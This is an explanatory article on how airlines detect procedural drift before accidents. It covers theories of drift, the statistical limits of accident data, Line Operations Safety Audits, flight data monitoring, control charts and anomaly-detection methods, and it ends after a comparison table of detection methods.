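# Monitoring normal operations to detect drift before accidents

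## What is procedural drift, and why do accident records miss it?

Procedural drift is the movement of an organisation's routine practice away from its written procedure over time. Researchers have described it in military aviation, spaceflight and shipping. Airlines look for it on ordinary flights by placing trained observers in the cockpit or analysing the data that aircraft record. Organisations that employ people to check the output of AI systems similarly need to know whether the reviewers still follow their instructions or have come to approve by habit.

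A standard operating procedure (SOP) is the written instruction for how to do a task. United Airlines' rules for the final descent, reported in AeroSafety World's *Normalization of Deviance* (2015), are a typical example. At 1,500 feet, the crew had to plan to have the landing gear down and a speed of 180 knots or less. Everything else had to be in place by 1,000 feet. If it was not, the monitoring pilot had to name the deviation aloud and the flying pilot had to correct it at once. If anything was still outside the limits at 500 feet, the monitoring pilot had to call for a go-around (breaking off the approach and climbing away), and the flying pilot had to comply.

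Suppose an airline finds that 4% of its approaches fall outside its limits for a stabilised approach. That figure measures the gap between practice and procedure at one moment, so it cannot establish drift. The share might have been 4% for ten years, or have fallen from 6%. Establishing drift requires repeated measurements against the same limits, because the procedure can change as well as the practice. Until 2010, United let crews wait until 500 feet to stabilise the approach on a clear day; it then set 1,000 feet for all conditions. A crew that kept stabilising its clear-day approaches at 700 feet would have complied with the old rule but not the new one.

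Some gaps also close again. Chris Sharber, the United first officer and simulator instructor whose talk the article covers, said that pilots revert to old procedures most often in the first 30 days after a change, and that airline mergers had made this common. A measurement taken in that month would find many departures from procedure, but they would not be drift in the sense that matters here.

### Three accounts of how practice moves

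The term "practical drift" comes from *Friendly Fire*, a book by US Army officer Scott Snook about a shootdown over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters under the control of a radar aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook analysed the event at the level of the individual, the group and the organisation, and proposed practical drift as the mechanism that connects them. His publisher, Princeton University Press, gives his definition as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People work around circumstances that a procedure does not cover, or find a shortcut that saves effort. If nothing bad follows, they do it again, and with repetition the new way becomes accepted as legitimate. Each group adapts to its own work in this way and sees nothing odd in the result. This becomes dangerous when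 the groups have to act together and each relies on the others to follow the written rules.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when the rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed. The official inquiry reported that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had broken internal rules under schedule pressure. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she took up the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial violations in depth and found that the actions fully complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and concluded that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. She used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how actions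 that outsiders called deviant after the accident had been normal to the people who took them.

Years of O-ring damage did not alarm anyone enough to stop the launches. To explain why, Vaughan's *System Effects* points to the order in which the evidence arrived. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less damage or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Other incidents were so unprecedented that nobody expected them to recur. When damage recurred often enough, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw did not threaten the flight. NASA's formal review before each launch did not correct that belief, because the senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' information and built on their conclusions. Vaughan found the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years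 later, with foam debris in place of O-rings.

Her case differs from Snook's in that NASA's engineers followed their procedures for deciding whether to launch, and in doing so widened the range of damage they accepted. An auditor who checked their conduct against the rules then in force would have found that they complied. To detect the drift, someone would have had to compare the damage on each flight with the original design expectation.

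In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gives the most general of the three accounts and explains the direction of drift. He pictured work as a space with three edges. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer functionally acceptable beyond the third, where an accident may follow. Inside the space, people vary how they do things from day to day, which he compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But workers also look for less effort and managers push for lower cost. These pressures move practice away from the first two edges, so it very likely migrates towards the third. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

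Rasmussen also gave a structural reason why people inside the system do not notice drift. Designers of hazardous systems install several defences so that no single failure causes a disaster, so a breach of one defence has no immediate visible effect. A worker who skips a check sees the same outcome as a worker who makes it, because some other defence holds. The remaining margin depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the worker cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operations had each made decisions that were sensible within their own area, but together those decisions made the accident possible.

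The three authors agree that a safe outcome is poor evidence of a safe practice, and that insiders learn the reverse from experience. They disagree about whether written procedure is the right standard to measure against. Rasmussen thought that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and he noted that civil servants who want to strike can do it by working exactly to the rules. He called a task instruction an unreliable standard for judging behaviour, and he wanted organisations to find the limits of safe operation and make them visible instead of fighting every deviation. This is a serious objection to any programme that only counts departures, because a crew can depart from an SOP and stay far from danger, or follow it and have little margin left. A useful measurement therefore has to record both whether the crew followed the manual and how close the flight came to a limit.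 Rasmussen still thought measurement was necessary, writing that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

### How long accidents take to show a change

For most of aviation's history, accidents were the obvious source of information. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Only eight were fatal, because IATA's definition also covers major structural damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured hull value to repair, whichever is lower. The most common kinds of accident were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage.

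An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year at the world average accident rate can expect 0.132 accidents a year, or one about every 7.6 years. At the lower rate of IATA's members, 0.72 accidents per million flights, it can expect one about every 14 years. If drift doubled the airline's risk from the world average, its chance of a year without an accident would fall from 88% to 77%, so its managers would most likely see no accidents in a given year either before or after the change.

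A standard formula gives the number of flights that the airline would need in order to confirm the change statistically. Let p₁ be the probability of the event per flight in an earlier period and p₂ the probability in a later one. By the usual normal approximation, each period must contain about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

flights. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a change that is real. For very rare events the formula reduces to a simple requirement. To confirm a doubling, the airline needs about 24 accidents in the first period and 47 in the second, however long it takes to collect them.

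Unstable approaches, those outside the airline's limits for speed, descent rate, path or configuration below a set height, are a far more common event. Sharber put the industry's average share of stable approaches at 96 to 97%, which leaves 3 to 4% unstable. With 4% as the starting point, the comparison looks like this:

| Change to confirm | Flights in each period | Time at 100,000 flights a year |
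|---|---|---|
| Accidents double, from 1.32 to 2.64 per million | about 18 million | about 178 years |
| Accidents rise by a quarter, from 1.32 to 1.65 per million | about 214 million | about 2,140 years |
| Unstable approaches double, from 4% to 8% | about 550 | 2 days |
| Unstable approaches rise by a quarter, from 4% to 5% | about 6,700 | 25 days |

The short times are somewhat optimistic because the formula treats flights as independent, when a week of bad weather or a busy season at one difficult airport will produce unstable approaches in clusters. A careful airline would compare the same months in different years and collect more than the minimum number of flights. Even if it needed ten times as many, it would have its answer within a year. The larger doubt is whether a rise in unstable approaches means a rise in accidents, which the calculation can't show.

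Airlines pool their accident data through IATA. The world's flights reach 18 million in under six months, so a doubling of the worldwide accident rate would show up fairly soon. Detecting a 25% rise would take about five and a half years of data in each period being compared. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) shows the rate falling from 1.61 accidents per million flights in 2016 to 1.06 in 2017, then rising to 1.45 in 2018. With about fifty accidents a year, chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction. The industry therefore watches a five-year rolling average, which smooths out random variation but takes longer to show a real change. A worldwide average also doesn't help an airline whose own practice is slipping while other airlines improve.

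Accidents are also poor evidence about procedure when they do happen. Investigators start from a flight that ended badly and work back, and as Rasmussen warned, they will easily find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice. Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage how many crews did the same thing that month and landed safely. Without that number, nobody can tell a rare lapse from a general habit or judge whether breaking the rule raised the risk. The findings also arrive late, if they arrive at all. Investigations routinely take more than a year, and according to IATA, states completed only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with their treaty obligations.

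### What incident reports and line checks leave out

Airlines have two older sources of information that do not depend on an accident. One is the incident report, in which a pilot describes something that went wrong or nearly did. Many US airlines collect these reports through voluntary aviation safety action programmes, and Sharber valued them because they give the human story behind an event, which recorded data lack. But a report exists only if the pilot noticed the event, thought it worth reporting and was willing to write it down. Crews do not report normalized departures, such as landing from a fast approach after years of doing so, because they no longer see them as incidents. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where a problem did not reach the safety staff unless engineers had defined it as serious. Counts of reports are also hard to interpret. If reports of a certain error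 double, crews may be making it twice as often, or they may have become twice as willing to admit it.

The other source is the line check, a scheduled flight on which an examiner from the airline sits in the cockpit and grades the crew. The pilots know that a bad result has consequences, so they follow procedure as closely as they can. The check therefore shows whether they know the procedure and can carry it out, but not what they do on the many other flights of the year. Drift of the kind that Snook described is the difference between the two. Line checks can still give some warning. At United, the instructors, evaluators and line check pilots named SOP compliance as a significant concern at their annual review, so they had evidently seen something. A departure from procedure that appears even during a check suggests that the crew no longer regards it as a departure. But examiners' impressions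 don't show how often crews depart from procedure, and examiners who once flew the line with the same habits may overlook them.

Accident files, incident reports and line checks all start from flights that someone singled out for a reason. Estimating ordinary practice requires data from flights that weren't chosen for their outcome and crews who aren't being graded. Airlines collect this data through Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers ride on scheduled flights and record what happens without naming the crew, and through flight data monitoring, in which analysts routinely examine recordings from ordinary flights.

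## How does a Line Operations Safety Audit observe a routine flight?

LOSA grew out of a request that Delta Air Lines made in 1994 to researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. The airline had developed a three-day course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate, share out the work and monitor each other, and it wanted to know whether its pilots did these things on ordinary flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, write in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (2003) that many Delta managers thought simulator sessions and line checks exposed gaps in proficiency but did not show how crews normally worked together. Within three months, airline and university observers rode on more than 450 scheduled flights and rated the crews' leadership, communication, workload management and monitoring.

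In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005), project leader Robert Helmreich says the early observations gave too little information about whether crews followed SOPs and what conditions they faced. The researchers worked with Continental Airlines to add both. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, date Continental's first full audit of threats and errors to 1996, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dates the change to 1997, and the Flight Safety Foundation counts an audit in 2000 as the first to cover the whole airline.

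The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, endorsed LOSA in 1999, and ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) became the standard manual. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) is a step-by-step guide for US airlines. They can run an audit without the FAA's approval and don't have to share the results with the FAA.

### The ten operating characteristics

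All three guides define LOSA by the same ten characteristics. ICAO and the developers say an audit must have all ten to count as a LOSA.

1. Observers ride in the cockpit jump seat on regular scheduled flights, never on line checks or training flights.
2. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit jointly.
3. Crews take part voluntarily and can refuse an observer without giving a reason.
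4. Observers record no names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline does not use the data for discipline.
5. Observers use a form designed to capture what affects a crew's performance, including the problems it met and how it handled them.
6. The observers are people whom pilots trust, with training and calibration in the method.
7. A trusted site, inside or outside the airline, holds the data.
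8. Representatives of the airline and its pilots check the data before anyone analyses them.
9. The analysis produces specific targets for improvement.
10. The airline reports the results to its pilots.

Klinect and colleagues class five of the audit's ten operating characteristics as ways to build pilots' trust, because a crew that fears punishment will fly as it would on a line check.

### Agreement, observers and training

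An audit starts with a written agreement in which managers and the pilots' association commit to keeping the data anonymous and not using them to discipline anyone. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that grew out of the Texas project and runs audits for airlines, will not start without a signed agreement. Every pilot then receives a letter about the audit. The FAA advises airlines to send this letter at least a month before the first observation. It also advises them to wait at least a year after a major accident before holding an audit, because crews would be too sensitive to observation to fly normally.

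The airline's departments also have to support the audit. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department ran a similar programme by itself. The data were valid, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened and were not receptive to the findings. A few years later, the same airline ran a successful LOSA under a committee that included both departments and the pilots' union.

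Management and the pilots' association each list candidates for observer, and the airline invites those who appear on both lists. Most observers are the airline's own line pilots, who know the procedures and arouse less suspicion than examiners would. The FAA suggests that outsiders who have worked on audits elsewhere make up 10 to 20% of the team, because staff can stop noticing problems in their own organisation. For a similar reason, observers also ride on aircraft types they do not fly. The LOSA Collaborative tries to limit each observer to 15 flights, since writing up one flight can take three to four hours.

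Training typically lasts five days. Observers spend two days in the classroom and two on trial observations, then return for a day to compare their work with the common standard. In class, they practise on short written cases. In one of the FAA's examples, a first officer runs the descent checklist from memory, which the standard operating procedures forbid. The captain notices but lets it pass, and everything is set correctly. The model answer is one error, which the captain detected and ignored, with no consequence. After the trial flights, the coordinator reviews the write-ups with each observer, discards any that lack detail, and can drop an observer who does not reach the standard.

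### In the jump seat

Before the flight, the observer asks the crew for permission and walks away so that the pilots can discuss it. If they decline, the observer takes another flight. Once aboard, the observer makes only brief notes in a pocket notebook, because filling in the observation form in the cockpit would distract the crew. Observers interrupt only if they believe the flight is in serious and immediate danger. During a quiet period, usually the cruise, they ask the pilots a few questions, such as whether line flying differs from what they learned in training. Crews often ask afterwards how they did, but the observer politely declines to say.

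ICAO's example of a completed observation form covers a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The captain had 35 years of airline experience, and the first officer had flown the type for one month. For most phases of the flight, the observer wrote a narrative and rated behaviours such as briefing and monitoring from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding).

The captain hurried before departure. His briefing left out construction work that had closed the last 2,000 feet of the runway, so the crew had no plan for abandoning the take-off. The first officer forgot to set the reference markers on his airspeed indicator, then accidentally skipped the checklist item that would have revealed the mistake. He noticed the unset markers during the take-off roll.

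The same crew handled its arrival well. Air traffic control changed the runway late and the area was busy, but the captain divided the work clearly and both pilots watched the traffic. The observer recorded that speed, descent rate, engine power, configuration and flight path were within limits at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet. The aircraft still drifted slightly and landed left of the centreline, which the observer attributed to the first officer's inexperience.

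### From narrative to code

After the flight, the observer codes the events in the narrative using a scheme called threat and error management. A threat is an event outside the crew's influence that makes the flight more complex and needs the crew's attention to maintain safety margins. Thunderstorms and closed runways are threats, and so are mistakes by people outside the crew, such as a fuelling error by ground staff. An error is an action or omission by the crew that departs from what the crew or the airline intended or expected. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from crew error and clearly reduces safety margins.

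Merritt and Klinect divide crew errors into three types:

- Aircraft handling errors affect the aircraft's direction, speed or configuration. A pilot can make them by hand or by giving the automation a wrong instruction.
- Procedural errors are departures from regulations, flight manuals or SOPs, such as an omitted callout or a checklist run from memory.
- Communication errors are misunderstandings between the pilots, or between the crew and people such as controllers and ground staff.

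A threat counts as mismanaged if it leads to a crew error, and an error counts as mismanaged if it leads to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. An error that nobody notices is not mismanaged if it has neither result, so a low rate of mismanagement can be partly due to luck. Observers therefore also record who detected each error, if anyone did, and how the crew responded.

The scheme codes errors separately from undesired aircraft states, which partly addresses Rasmussen's objection to counting departures from procedure. An airline can see how often its crews depart from the manual and how often those departures reduce the aircraft's safety margin.

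Merritt and Klinect give the case of a crew preparing an approach to runway 26L. One of the pilots mistakenly enters the approach to 26R, the parallel runway, into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The SOP requires the crew to cross-check the entry, but the check misses the mistake. The crew activates the approach, and the aircraft starts to fly towards the wrong runway. Under their scheme, an observer could code the case like this:

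| Event | Code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot enters 26R instead of 26L | Aircraft handling error (automation) | Mismanaged, because it leads to an undesired aircraft state |
| The cross-check misses the wrong entry | No new error if the crew made the check; error recorded as undetected | The wrong entry stays in the computer |
| The aircraft flies towards 26R | Undesired aircraft state | Managed, if the crew returns safely to the approach for 26L |

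Merritt and Klinect advise the crew to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand towards the correct runway before working out what went wrong. A crew that does this has managed the undesired aircraft state, even though it mismanaged the error.

Small changes to these events would change the coding. If a controller had switched the runway late and the crew had made the wrong entry in their hurry, the observer would also record a mismanaged threat. If the crew had skipped the cross-check, the observer would record a second, procedural error and have to judge whether the pilots forgot the check or chose not to make it.

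### Checking, reporting and repeating

The observers know flying better than they know the codes, so an analyst compares each form with its narrative and corrects the coding. A roundtable of about three to five representatives of the airline and its pilots then checks the recorded threats and errors against the airline's manuals. If an observer logged a missing callout that no manual requires, the roundtable deletes the error. Managers who took part in the review will find unwelcome results harder to dismiss.

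The final report typically runs to 60 pages. It gives rates of threats, errors and undesired aircraft states, and compares the airline's fleets with each other and the airline with other, unnamed airlines. The narratives accompany the report, so a manager who sees a high rate of an error can read about the flights behind it without learning who flew or observed them. The rates also help identify the cause of an error. As the FAA points out, if 5% of crews make a certain callout error, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% make it, the procedure is probably at fault.

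ICAO wants the report to describe problems and leave the solutions to the departments concerned. Management and the pilots' association then tell the pilots what the audit found and what will change. The process takes 6 to 12 months. The FAA recommends repeating it every three years, which allows time to make changes and let them settle.

An airline can detect drift only by repeating the audit, and the number of flights observed limits how small a change it can detect. Merritt and Klinect drew on an archive of 4,532 observations from 25 audits, an average of about 180 flights each. The FAA recommends observing at least 50 flights per fleet. If 16% of 50 approaches are unstable, the true share for that fleet could plausibly be between 6% and 26%.

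In an example from the FAA's guide, an airline's unstable approaches fall from 16% to 12% of flights between two audits, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. It would need nearly 1,200 flights in each audit to confirm a change of that size, by the formula given earlier for comparing two periods. With 300 in each, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in six. An audit can reveal that a departure from procedure is common, and a repeat can confirm a large change, but both could easily miss a slow drift of a few percentage points. The FAA suggests using recorded flight data to follow such measures between audits.

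### Judging whether a departure was deliberate

ICAO defines intentional noncompliance as "wilful deviation" from regulations or the airline's procedures. Its code book has one code for approach callouts that a crew omits intentionally and another for those it omits through a procedural slip. It has similar pairs for omitted checklists, unverified altitude settings and failures to go around from an unstable approach. The observer often cannot tell from the crew's actions alone which code applies, and has to infer what the pilots intended.

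On the Pittsburgh flight, the pilots repeatedly failed to cross-check changes to the altitude setting after the aircraft climbed through 10,000 feet. The observer saw no sign that the captain intended to make the checks, and coded the omission as intentional noncompliance because it happened several times. Repetition makes a momentary lapse less likely, but the omission would look the same if it had become so routine that the pilots no longer noticed it. The first officer, who had flown this aircraft type for a month, might also have been following the captain's example. Intent is easier to judge in other cases. A pilot is unlikely to run a checklist from memory by accident, and the captain in the training example saw this happen and said nothing.

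The FAA accepts that LOSA cannot "go inside the pilot's head", and looks to voluntary reports for that. In *State of the Art LOSA* (2005), a study for the French civil aviation authority, Joseph and Moulin argued more broadly that observation alone cannot reliably sort errors into types, because the right type often depends on the pilot's account. A pilot who uses the wrong words on the radio may have misspoken, may not know the standard phrase, or may have decided not to bother with it. Without the pilot's explanation, they wrote, the observer's interpretation remains a hypothesis that needs validation. They also questioned whether a crew that leaves an error uncorrected has failed, since the crew may have judged the error harmless and saved its attention for something else.

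A later change in the scheme reduced the problem. In 2002, ICAO listed five types of error: intentional noncompliance, procedural, communication, proficiency and operational decision. The three types that Merritt and Klinect used in 2006 do not depend on intent, so a skipped cross-check is a procedural error whether or not the crew meant to skip it. The total is therefore safer to use than the share that observers labelled deliberate.

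It is unclear how far two observers would agree on that label. The guides from ICAO, the FAA and the method's developers give no inter-rater figures. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by Don Gunther, Continental's director of human factors and safety, to the Flight Safety Foundation. He said that non-pilots made about 15% of the airline's observations and that these differed very little from the pilots' in content and grading, but he gave no figures for the difference. An ordinary audit cannot measure agreement because it normally puts only one observer on each flight. An airline could measure it by having all its observers code the same video, which the FAA already suggests as a training exercise.

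Any such figure would have to allow for chance. Suppose two observers each label 10% of errors as deliberate, entirely at random. They would still agree on 82% of the errors, mostly because both would call most of them unintentional. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agreed on 91% of the errors, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

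The later checks help little, because the analyst and the roundtable did not see the flight and have only the observer's narrative. A count of intentional noncompliance is best read as the number of deviations that looked deliberate to a trained observer. A rise in the count between two audits could mean that crews were behaving differently, or that a new team of observers was quicker to see intent.

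### Beyond the cockpit

ICAO wrote in 2002 that the method could also be used for air traffic control, maintenance, cabin crew and dispatch (the office that plans and follows an airline's flights). A major airline began to adapt it for dispatchers that year. ICAO then sponsored a version for air traffic control, the Normal Operations Safety Survey, and Merritt and Klinect report that the first trials took place in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also mention studies for the ramp, where ground crews load and service aircraft. According to the FAA, experts in each job have to draw up a list of threats and errors specific to it. A dispatcher's miscalculation, for example, counts as a threat in an audit of the pilots who receive it, but as an error in an audit of dispatchers.

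## How does flight data monitoring turn recordings into evidence of drift?

Between audits, an airline can track some of the same measures through flight data monitoring (FDM). In the US, an approved FDM programme is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). An audit covers a few hundred flights every few years, while FDM can cover almost every flight. FDM can therefore reveal much smaller changes, provided the aircraft's sensors measure what is changing.

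### From crash investigation to routine monitoring

US authorities first required flight recorders in 1958. These captured six parameters, including airspeed, heading and altitude, and investigators read them after accidents. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), British Airways and TAP Air Portugal pioneered the monitoring of routine flights in the early 1960s. The foundation's 1993 study for the FAA coined the term FOQA and found about 25 airlines with such programmes. The FAA then ran a demonstration project with US airlines. According to a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, reprinted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), Alaska, Continental, United and US Airways had programmes by December 1997, as did about 33 airlines elsewhere. The report cites a preliminary FAA estimate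 that monitoring 50 aircraft would cost $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million in fuel, engine maintenance and accident costs. Other US airlines held back mainly because they feared that regulators, journalists or litigants would obtain the data. In April 2004, the FAA issued an advisory circular with its fullest guidance yet on setting up a programme.

ICAO made monitoring an international standard on 1 January 2005 for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg, and recommended it above 20,000 kg. Member states that do not comply with the standard must notify ICAO. European authorities adopted the same 27,000 kg threshold, and *Applying artificial neural networks for multidimensional anomaly detection* (Nichanian, Koch and Li, 2025) describes monitoring above it as mandatory. The United States still leaves the choice to airlines, and the FAA's *Agency Information Collection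 Activities* (2026) reports that 57 operators have a voluntary FOQA programme.

### From the aircraft to the safety office

A modern airliner must be able to store at least 88 parameters for 25 hours, and a Boeing 787 records about 2,000 for 50 hours. The parameters include the aircraft's position and speed, the pilots' control inputs, and the state of the engines, flaps and landing gear. Airlines usually collect the data from a quick access recorder (QAR), an onboard recorder that makes data easy to download after ordinary flights. Staff remove a memory card or plug in a handheld device, or the aircraft sends the data over a wireless link.

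The download is a stream of binary numbers. According to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, ground software converts it into feet, knots and degrees using a data map specific to each aircraft model and variant. An analyst then has to deal with gaps, faulty readings and different recording rates. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Airbus A320 data in which the recorder stored vertical acceleration eight times a second, pitch four times and airspeed once.

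Sampling rates can affect a measurement of drift. An aircraft landing at 135 knots covers about 70 metres a second. If the recorder checks once a second whether the wheels are on the ground, it registers touchdown half a second late on average, or about 35 metres too far down the runway. At four checks a second, the average error is about 9 metres. An airline that changed from one recorder to the other would see its average recorded touchdown point move by about 26 metres, even though its pilots were landing as before.

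Decisions about which flights to keep also affect the results. Nichanian and colleagues removed the few go-arounds from their data because they were studying wind during completed approaches. An airline checking whether crews followed its approach rules would have to keep them, since the rules often require a go-around.

The software next searches each flight for exceedances, recorded values beyond a limit that the monitoring programme sets. Xu and colleagues defined a hard landing as a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g, one and a half times normal gravity, and found 282 in 37,929 flights, or 0.74%. Most programmes look for many kinds of event and often grade them by severity. Nichanian and colleagues reported at least one exceedance in roughly 4% of flights.

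An analyst checks that each event is real and not a sensor error, then judges its severity using weather data and any report the pilots filed. Only the gatekeeper, a trusted person, can link flight data to a crew, so the gatekeeper contacts the crew if the analyst needs their account. Trend reports show how often each event occurs across many flights, by fleet, airport or month, and the airline's departments use them to change training, procedures or maintenance. US airlines with approved programmes must invite FAA inspectors to review these trends at least once a quarter. If an event keeps recurring after a correction, the FAA expects the airline to look again for its cause.

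### Exceedances and whole distributions

Exceedance counts include only flights that crossed a limit. Analysts can also examine the distribution of a measurement across all flights, including the large majority that were uneventful. The FAA calls the values collected for this purpose "routine operational measurements."

Suppose an airline's aircraft touch down on average 450 metres past the runway threshold, with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and the monitoring programme sets a limit of 750 metres. If the touchdown points follow a normal distribution, the limit lies three standard deviations above the average, and about 0.13% of landings exceed it. Pilots then start touching down farther along the runway, and the average moves to 520 metres. The limit is now 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the share of landings that exceed it rises to about 1.07%.

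In 100 flights, the airline should expect about one exceedance after the change and will most likely have seen none before it. A single long landing would not persuade anyone that practice had moved, and there is a 34% chance that the 100 flights contain none at all. The average gives a much clearer answer. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the average of a sample, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of flights:

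100 m ÷ √100 = 10 m

The average has moved 70 metres, or seven standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. By the formula given earlier for comparing two periods, the airline would need roughly 1,070 flights in each period to confirm the rise in exceedances. The equivalent formula for averages is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (change in average)²

and it gives only 32.

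The average alone can mislead, however. Suppose that the average stays at 450 metres but landings become less consistent, so that the standard deviation grows to 130 metres:

| Touchdown points | Share beyond 750 m | Chance of no exceedance in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average 450 m, standard deviation 100 m | 0.13% | 87% |
| Average 520 m, standard deviation 100 m | 1.07% | 34% |
| Average 450 m, standard deviation 130 m | 1.05% | 35% |

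The second and third rows have almost the same exceedance rate but call for different responses. The whole fleet is landing longer in one case, while in the other some landings have become longer and others shorter. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by tracking both the average and the spread. Real touchdown points also tend to have a longer tail on the far side than a normal curve, so an airline should count its actual exceedances instead of calculating them from the average.

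Keeping the full distribution also keeps past and present flights comparable when the limit changes. If the airline lowered its limit from 750 to 700 metres with no change in flying, exceedances would rise from 0.13% to 0.62%. An analyst who had only the old counts might mistake this rise for drift. With the recorded values, the analyst can apply the new limit to past flights and see that the flying has not changed.

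Analysts can't tell from a distribution alone how much movement is dangerous. An average of 520 metres is far inside the limit, and on a long dry runway the extra 70 metres may hardly matter. The exceedance limit marks where the airline judges that the margin becomes too small, so analysts need to look at both the distribution and the exceedances.

### Separating a trend from noise

Monthly averages vary even when pilots fly exactly as before. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, shows how much variation to expect from chance. The airline plots each month's average around a centre line taken from an earlier period and draws limits three standard errors above and below it. With 100 landings a month, the limits in the touchdown example are 420 and 480 metres. A rise from 441 metres one month to 459 the next is within those limits and needs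 no explanation, but the airline should investigate a month that averages 520 metres.

If practice does not change, a monthly average falls outside these limits by chance about once in 370 months. But drift may be too gradual to cross them quickly. Suppose eight successive monthly averages are 455, 461, 458, 466, 463, 471, 469 and 474 metres. None reaches 480, and the airline should expect fewer than two exceedances in all 800 landings. But all eight are above the centre line, and many users of control charts treat eight successive points on the same side as a signal. If each month were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that a given set of eight would all fall on the same side is 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8%.

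A cumulative sum chart raises the alarm slightly sooner because it adds up small differences instead of judging each month by itself. For this airline, a standard version would be

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + monthly average − 455)

with an alarm when S exceeds 50. The 455 is the centre line plus half a standard error, so the sum ignores very small movements. In the eight months above, S goes from 0 to 6, 9, 20, 28, 44 and then 58, which triggers the alarm in the seventh month.

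Like the formula for comparing two periods, these limits understate the variation when bad weather affects many flights at once. If weather alone moved the monthly average by a typical 10 metres, in addition to the 10 metres from chance, limits at 420 and 480 metres would give a false alarm about once in 30 months instead of once in 370. An airline can avoid this by basing the limits on how much its monthly averages have varied in the past, and by charting each airport separately. It also has to allow for the number of charts it keeps, because 200 charts with properly set limits would still produce a false alarm by chance roughly every two months.

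The choice of centre line matters even more for detecting drift. If the airline recalculated the line every year from its latest flights, a slow change would move the line too and might never trigger an alarm. Vaughan described a similar process at NASA, where engineers came to treat each new level of damage as expected. The airline therefore has to keep the original centre line until it decides that the new practice is acceptable.

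### Letting software find unusual flights

With both exceedances and control charts, an analyst must choose in advance what to measure. Anomaly detection instead compares many parameters at once and picks out flights that differ from the rest. Nichanian and colleagues tested one such method on 1,332 A320 approaches to Tenerife South Airport between 2018 and 2022. The headwind there can rise by up to 40 knots in the last three nautical miles, which disturbs the aircraft's speed and path. Their software grouped the approaches by how the headwind changed and found 88 affected by wind shifts, while the airline's monitoring had found 27. Many of the other crews had presumably kept within the limits despite the wind, so counting exceedances gave the airline no reason to study how they did it.

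Finding more flights is useful only if analysts don't spend most of their time on false alarms. Researchers at the University of Malta and the company QuAero measured this in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025). They analysed 132 parameters over the last three minutes of 674 flights into Detroit by a single aircraft, using data from a public NASA database. One method, the local outlier factor (LOF), treats each flight as a point in space, with similar flights close together. It then compares how crowded the space is around a flight and around its nearest neighbours. A score of about 1 means the two are equally crowded, and a higher score means the flight is more isolated.

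With the standard threshold of 1, LOF flagged 115 flights, but industry experts accepted only 25 as genuine anomalies, mostly unstable approaches and late preparation of the aircraft for landing. The researchers then raised the threshold to about 1.4, which they calculated from the spread of the scores. They compared the results with fixed limits of the kind airlines use and with two methods that sort flights into clusters:

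| Method | Flights flagged | Genuine anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| K-means clustering | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 55 | 21 | 34 |
| LOF, standard threshold | 115 | 25 | 90 |
| LOF, raised threshold | 26 | 25 | 1 |

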